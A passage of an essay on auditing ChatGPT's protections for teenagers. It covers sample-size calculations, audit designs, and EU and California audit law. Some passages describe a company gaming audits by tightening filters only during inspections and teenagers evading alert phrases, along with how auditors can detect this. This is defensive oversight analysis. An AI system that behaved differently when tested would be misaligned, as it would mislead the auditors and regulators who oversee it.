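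The same formula applies to age detection. ChatGPT classifies accounts, so the sample size is the number of accounts rather than the 1,000 prompts. If five accounts never switched, the detection rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 45%.

Comparing two rates takes a different formula. To detect a change from p₁ to p₂, each period needs this many independent replies:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

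The 1.96 keeps the risk of reporting a change that isn't there to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The square brackets contain the variation expected from chance, and dividing by the square of the gap means that an auditor who wants to detect half the gap needs about four times as many replies. For a fall from 33% to 23%:

7.84 × (0.2211 + 0.1771) / 0.01 ≈ 312

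The audit had 201 replies in each period. If the replies were independent, the fall in hotline referrals would be about 2.2 standard errors, just enough to be statistically significant. But many of the prompts belonged to longer sequences, and replies within a conversation tend to be similar. If ChatGPT has been offering sympathy without a phone number, its next reply will probably leave the number out too.

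Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between replies in the same conversation. A conversation provides as much information as m independent replies when ρ = 0, but only as much as one reply when ρ = 1. With ten replies and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The auditor then needs 312 × 3.7, about 1,155 replies, which means 116 conversations in each period. Under the same assumptions, the audit's ten-point fall would be only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

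The 0.3 is a guess that an auditor should replace with a figure from a pilot study. One-message conversations would avoid the problem and need only 312 replies, but they could not show whether ChatGPT keeps offering help as a conversation goes on.

Pairing can make the test cheaper. Some prompts almost always produce a hotline and others almost never do, and in an unpaired comparison those differences between prompts add noise. An auditor who sends the same prompt in both periods can compare each reply with its partner, so only the prompts whose result changed matter. If b is the share that lost a hotline and c the share that gained one, the number of pairs is:

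n = 7.84 × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

Suppose the replies to 15% of prompts stopped including a hotline and the replies to another 5% started including one. The net fall is still ten points, but the auditor needs only about 149 pairs of replies instead of 312 replies in each period. If the changes cluster within conversations as before, the auditor needs 56 conversations in each period instead of 116.

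Common Sense Media used the same prompts both times, so it could run this analysis on its existing data. The gain might be small, though. Hotlines almost disappeared from replies about depression and became much more common in replies about drugs, so b and c may both be large. In that case, an auditor would learn more by analyzing each topic separately, with enough prompts on each.

### A stronger version of the audit

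A new audit could put each of the disputed findings to a separate test.

| Question | Accounts to compare | Number | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ChatGPT name a hotline when one is needed? | Teen accounts and adult twins, in the same weeks | 116 ten-message conversations each | No hotline in the reply or in the two before it |
| Does a parent get an alert? | No history, four weeks of homework chats, or four weeks of sensitive chats | 20 accounts each | No alert within an hour |
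| Does a parent get a false alarm? | Teenagers who are sad about a bad mark or a breakup but in no danger | 20 accounts | Any alert |
| Does age detection work? | Accounts registered as 19, used either like a 13-year-old's or like a 19-year-old's | 30 accounts each | Wrong age category after two weeks |

**Hotlines.** The two groups would send 2,320 messages in total, far fewer than Common Sense Media sent. Testing adult twins only after the launch would show what all of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers add, which is probably what parents most want to know. To isolate the effect of a future launch, the auditor would need to test both groups before and after it. This would take roughly twice as many conversations in each group and period, because all four rates contain chance error.

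The messages should not mention age, and the auditor should check each day that ChatGPT still treats the adult accounts as adult. If memory stays on, each conversation needs its own account, for a total of 232. As a compromise, the auditor could use fewer accounts by switching memory off for most conversations and leaving it on for a random sample.

To test the alerts sent to parents, the testers would link each teenager's account to a parent's account at least 24 hours before sending the first crisis message, and they would use the same subscription plan for every account. They would watch for alerts for a week, since one of the earlier alerts took three days. After the test, they would unlink the accounts from the teenager's account. ChatGPT notifies the parent when this happens, so the testers could confirm that its messages were reaching the parent's account.

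Twenty accounts in each group are enough to detect a large effect of chat history. If 10% of accounts without sensitive chats and 50% of accounts with them produced an alert, the sample-size formula for comparing two rates gives about 17 accounts per group. To reduce the work for OpenAI's reviewers, the auditor could start with 12 new accounts and decide in advance to test more only if the result still needs explaining. If none of 12 valid accounts produced an alert, that would already justify a warning to parents.

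**Age detection.** The accounts would run for four weeks, twice as long as OpenAI says it needs, and send a few messages a day at plausible times. ChatGPT's settings show whether it treats an account as under 18, so testers would not have to infer this from its behaviour. They also need accounts that behave like real 19-year-olds', because a system that put everyone in Teen mode would pass a test that used only children's accounts. Some adults have complained of being put in Teen mode by mistake, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

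The auditor should write down every definition of failure before the first test and register a dated copy with an outside body. Common Sense Media made a good start by setting out its questions in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* before testing the product. Pre-registration also fixes the main measure, the number of accounts and the rule for stopping. Without a fixed main measure, an auditor could see both the ten-point fall in hotlines and the three-point fall in all resources, then choose which to treat as the main result.

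Under the registered plan, auditors should judge whether each feature does what the company promised and whether that promise is good enough. Study Hours would pass the first test, but the promise itself might not be good enough.

Common Sense Media requires ChatGPT to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. If a category has 25 prompts and ChatGPT detects 22 of them, it scores 88%. But a chatbot with a true rate of 95% would detect 22 or fewer about 13% of the time. The auditor should therefore decide before testing whether such a result counts as a failure or calls for more prompts.

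The 116 conversations in each group should be ordinary. A teenager might ask about chemistry, mention not wanting to be here any more, and drop the subject when ChatGPT responds. Clinicians who treat adolescents could write these conversations, using the wording of donated chats where they have consent. In a separate set of 30 elicitation tests, testers could persist, rephrase and invent excuses, as they did with the kitchen knives. If none of the 30 produced dangerous instructions, the failure rate under such pressure would probably be below 10%. The auditor should report the two sets of results separately.

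## Who should audit chatbots, and what access do they need?

Common Sense Media and OpenAI disagree about why most of the test accounts produced no parental alert. OpenAI's records could probably settle this, because they should show when the testers linked each pair of accounts and whether the system flagged any messages. An outsider with an ordinary account sees only that no alert came. An auditor hired by OpenAI could read the records but might not be free to publish them. A researcher with a legal right to data could request data on how often real disclosures lead to alerts, which test accounts cannot show.

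| | Outsiders with ordinary accounts | Auditors whom a company must hire by law | Researchers or regulators with a right to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | What any user sees | Internal documents, controls and test results | Records of real use, often as totals |
| Who pays | Charities, universities or newspapers | The company | Research funders or taxpayers |
| Who may publish | The outsiders, if they accept the legal risk | Usually the company, sometimes only in summary | The researchers or regulator, within privacy and secrecy rules |
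| How it can fail | The company closes the accounts or sues, and nobody learns why the chatbot failed | The auditor wants to be hired again, or checks paperwork instead of replies | The law doesn't cover the product, or the company's definitions hide the problem |

A safe harbour for unannounced testing would remove much of the outsiders' legal risk, but it would not show them anything inside the company.

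### Europe's paid audits of feeds

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The company pays for the audit, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) confirms. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the audit report must recommend specific measures. The law also requires that the report be published, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

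The first Digital Services Act audit reports came out in late 2024. The audits checked 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to the Dutch magazine Compact (2026). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the next year's reports on 21 platforms and two search engines. Deloitte and KPMG both sell these audits, so their summaries are a better guide to what the audits covered than to how good they were.

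Auditors therefore do sometimes criticise the platforms that pay them, but auditing standards vary. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms checked compliance with one rule on influencers' disclosure of paid promotion. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors interpreted the rule differently and some tested compliance much more rigorously than others.

X's change of auditor is more worrying. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers, including on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different firm, BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) treats the switch as X's response to the criticism. X may have had other reasons, but any auditor hoping for five years of fees can see that it might lose the last four years' fees if its first report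 is harsh.

In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warned of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their practices look legitimate. They wanted auditors to start from concrete scenarios that name the person affected, the harm and the part of the system involved. One of their scenarios, a young adult in a personal crisis whose feed shows too much self-harm content, is close to a persona test.

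Much of a DSA audit consists of analysing the platform's own risk assessment. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes this assessment as covering everything from elections to gender-based violence. An auditor who relies on it alone may never test a risk that the platform left out.

### Do Europe's rules cover ChatGPT?

The Digital Services Act's audit rules now cover chatbots, at least in part. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027 OpenAI must start assessing and reducing systemic risks, including harm to minors and to users' mental well-being. It must also hire an independent auditor, whose first report will probably not appear before late 2027.

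It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the auditor will examine. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), but many conversations never involve a search. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging, so it could treat ChatGPT's search and chat separately too. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may still have to assess chat as a "related system".

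ChatGPT would probably run a search if a teenager asked for news about a weight-loss drug, but it might not if a teenager wrote that everyone would be better off without them. A narrow reading of the law would leave out the second conversation, which matters more.

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and whether the company's safeguards are adequate. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, and non-profits and others who have not been vetted can also use this route.

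The public route is useful for feeds, where posts and view counts are often visible to everyone, but much less useful for ChatGPT, where normally only the user and the company can see a conversation. A researcher who wants to know how often suicidal users get a hotline number would need vetted access, and OpenAI might refuse it by arguing that the designation covers only search.

### What Adam's Law requires

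California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties begin on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It applies to "companion chatbots", but defines them by what they can do rather than how companies market them, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

The final text of *SB 1119*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), defines a child safety audit as a check of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that a company needs to comply with the law. The statute calls the auditor a third party, but the company chooses and pays the auditor, so this is not a third-party audit in the sense used here. The auditor doesn't have to talk to the chatbot. The audit report must document the tests of the company's safeguards, but the company may have run those tests itself.

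The main rules for the audits are:

- **Frequency:** The company needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases the chatbot if that is later. It needs another every two years, and also before any major update that its own risk assessment finds more dangerous to children.
- **Reporting:** The company has 30 business days to send the state's Attorney General a summary of the report, and 90 days to post a shorter one on its website.
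- **The full report:** The Attorney General can obtain it only "for cause". The company may redact trade secrets and private information, and the Attorney General must keep the report confidential.
- **Exemption:** Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue do not need an audit. This probably exempts most firms that make only companion apps.

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, with different independence rules. Which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Under the version that applies if it doesn't, the auditor and the company may have no financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the lead auditor must certify the findings under penalty of perjury. The report must also explain its methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

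California enacted AB 1405 on 9 September, so the other version, which contains none of these safeguards, should apply. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other tie would impair their objectivity. An earlier draft would also have barred them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit.

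The state has until 1 January 2029 to open its register of auditors, which is also the deadline for most companies' first audits. A company that finishes early could use an unregistered auditor, and AB 1405's independence rules might not apply to that auditor. Adam's Law would still require the auditor to be independent, but with little detail on what independence means. The governor also signed SB 813, which the journalist Richard Ramos describes as a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law.

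Adam's Law also changes what auditors should test. A chatbot may not use earlier conversations with a child under 16 in later ones unless a parent with a linked account allows it, so a fresh account will be a fairly realistic test for these children in California. For 16- and 17-year-olds, memory may be on by default if the company has effective controls to stop it from weakening the safety measures.

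The ban does not cover information needed for a child's safety. A chatbot could still connect a child's past overdose with a later question about painkillers, and an auditor should check whether it does.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill's March text, describes three provisions that the final law lacks: yearly audits, a yearly public report by the Attorney General, and access for researchers to anonymised audit data.

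In April, CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) objected on behalf of business groups that a children's bill should not create new obligations towards adult users. The audits now cover only children's safety, so Adam's Law does not require anyone to check how a chatbot treats a 30-year-old with psychosis.

### Two proposals that would test the replies

Unlike Adam's Law, the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act*, a bill that Senators Curtis and Schiff introduced in June 2026, would require auditors to test a chatbot's actual replies every year, including with tests that try to provoke failures. Auditors would use "controlled test accounts" and could do this without seeing any child's real messages. Congress had apparently not passed the bill by early December 2026.

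Its audit rules closely resemble those in the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, a California ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed together in 2026. OpenAI has therefore publicly supported more direct testing than California now requires. But the proposal defined "severe harm" narrowly, as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. A chatbot could reinforce a teenager's delusions for months without causing such an injury.

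Both texts would keep full audit reports confidential. They would let approved researchers study combined, anonymised results, but only if the researchers agreed not to work out which company was which. An average failure rate of 10% across five chatbots could mean that all five fail 10% of the time, or that four fail 2.5% of the time and one, which parents would want to identify, fails 40% of the time.

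### Who should pay the auditor?

The SAFE KIDS bill has the strictest rule on money. An auditor must not have received funding, pay or gifts from a chatbot company in the previous three years, and may not accept any during the audit. But the company must also pay for the audit. If the audit fee counts as funding, an auditor could be paid only after finishing, and would then have to wait three years before auditing another company. If each audit firm could do one audit every four years, six companies that need yearly audits would require 24 qualified audit firms.

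A common fund would avoid this problem. Chatbot companies would pay a levy into it, and the regulator would choose the auditors and pay them from the fund. The trial of environmental audits described earlier suggests that auditors report more accurately under such an arrangement. Companies would also lose the power to drop a critical auditor, as X did.

Common Sense Media is a harder case because it takes money from OpenAI and drafted a ballot measure with the company. It still rated ChatGPT for Teens harshly, but these ties could influence less visible decisions, such as which company's product to test first. The group also campaigns for stricter rules, which gives it a reason to look for failures.

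Outsiders with ties like these can still do useful work if they disclose them, register their plan in advance and publish enough transcripts for others to check. Official auditors need stricter rules because the public may never see their full reports. Under the SAFE KIDS bill, recent money from OpenAI would disqualify Common Sense Media as an official auditor, but the group could keep testing chatbots as an outsider.

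### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two companies voluntarily gave outside evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

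OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. With a three-month delay, users could learn about a dangerous version of a chatbot only after the company has replaced it.

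These assessors can see far more than ordinary outsiders and can publish more freely than most hired auditors. But no law requires the arrangement, so the company could decline to renew it after a bad report. It is also unclear whether any of the agreed scopes includes vulnerable users. METR's work at OpenAI earlier in the autumn examined how well the company monitors its own AI agents, an important but very different concern. The companies could easily add a question such as why a parent never received an alert. Someone with access to internal systems could answer that much faster than an outsider.

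### What access would solve the main problems?

Auditors need four things from chatbot companies, and only one of them involves data about real users.

1. **Test accounts that behave like real ones.** These accounts should have the same filters, hidden instructions, age estimation and model routing as an ordinary account. The company could waive phone checks and limits on the number of accounts, which cost auditors a lot of time.

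A company may treat the official accounts more carefully. An auditor can check for this by also running a smaller number of secret accounts. If the chatbot fails in 2 of 100 conversations on official accounts and 12 of 100 on secret ones, the gap is almost three standard errors, and the auditor should stop trusting the official accounts.

2. **Notice of changes.** Every reply should carry a version number that changes whenever the model, the hidden instructions or the filters do, and a public log should give the dates. Companies should not announce only the changes they consider important. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT so flattering to be subtle. Adam's Law has a similar weakness, because its duties apply to updates that "materially" change a chatbot, and the company makes that judgement first.

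Auditors also need old versions to remain available for a while. If a chatbot's failure rate rises after an update, they can then run the same conversations on both versions on the same day.

3. **Synthetic user histories.** An auditor should be able to load months of invented conversations into a test account. This would save nearly all the work of building histories one conversation at a time. The company's normal memory system would have to process the loaded conversations, because a list of facts typed in by hand might affect the chatbot differently. The auditor should also build a few histories the slow way and compare the results.

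4. **Totals of real incidents.** For each age group, the company should report how many people its system flagged for signs of suicidal intent, how many of them received a hotline number, and how many alerts went to parents. It should also have people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, so that readers know how much the system misses.

California will collect part of this from July 2027, when an existing law starts requiring companion-chatbot companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year how many crisis referrals they made. But as with OpenAI's own hotline figures, the total will mean little unless the state also learns how many people needed a referral.

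### Privacy, secrets and gaming

A company can reasonably object that no auditor should browse through teenagers' conversations. Auditors can use test accounts, version numbers and synthetic histories without doing so. For the totals, the company could run the count using a researcher's definitions, while a regulator checks a sample. The company could withhold any figure below ten, because a count of one 13-year-old in a small region might identify the child.

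Strict privacy rules still have a cost, because auditors would have to rely on donated chats to check how realistic their simulated teenagers are.

The security objection is strongest for details such as a filter's exact settings, which could help people get around it. Adam's Law lets a company forbid an auditor to copy documents and require the auditor to read them on its premises. That is a sensible way to protect a filter's settings, but security would be a poor reason to conceal how often the filter fails. California's legislature justified keeping the reports confidential as a way to protect companies' "proprietary information", a phrase that a company could easily interpret too broadly. A company that redacts the report it gives the Attorney General must say so and explain why. The same rule should apply to the summary it publishes.

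Publication can also make safeguards easier to evade. If an auditor reveals which phrases trigger an alert to parents, some teenagers will avoid those phrases. The auditor can instead publish detection rates by topic and give the exact phrases only to the company. The company's rivals might pose as researchers to get test accounts, so an outside body should approve applicants and forbid them to share what they learn with competitors.

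A company that is audited every two years has plenty of warning, so it could tighten its filters for the inspection and loosen them afterwards. Outsiders can catch this by running the same conversations from ordinary accounts in the months before and after the inspection. If the results are much worse outside the inspection period, the regulator can demand the company's log of changes.
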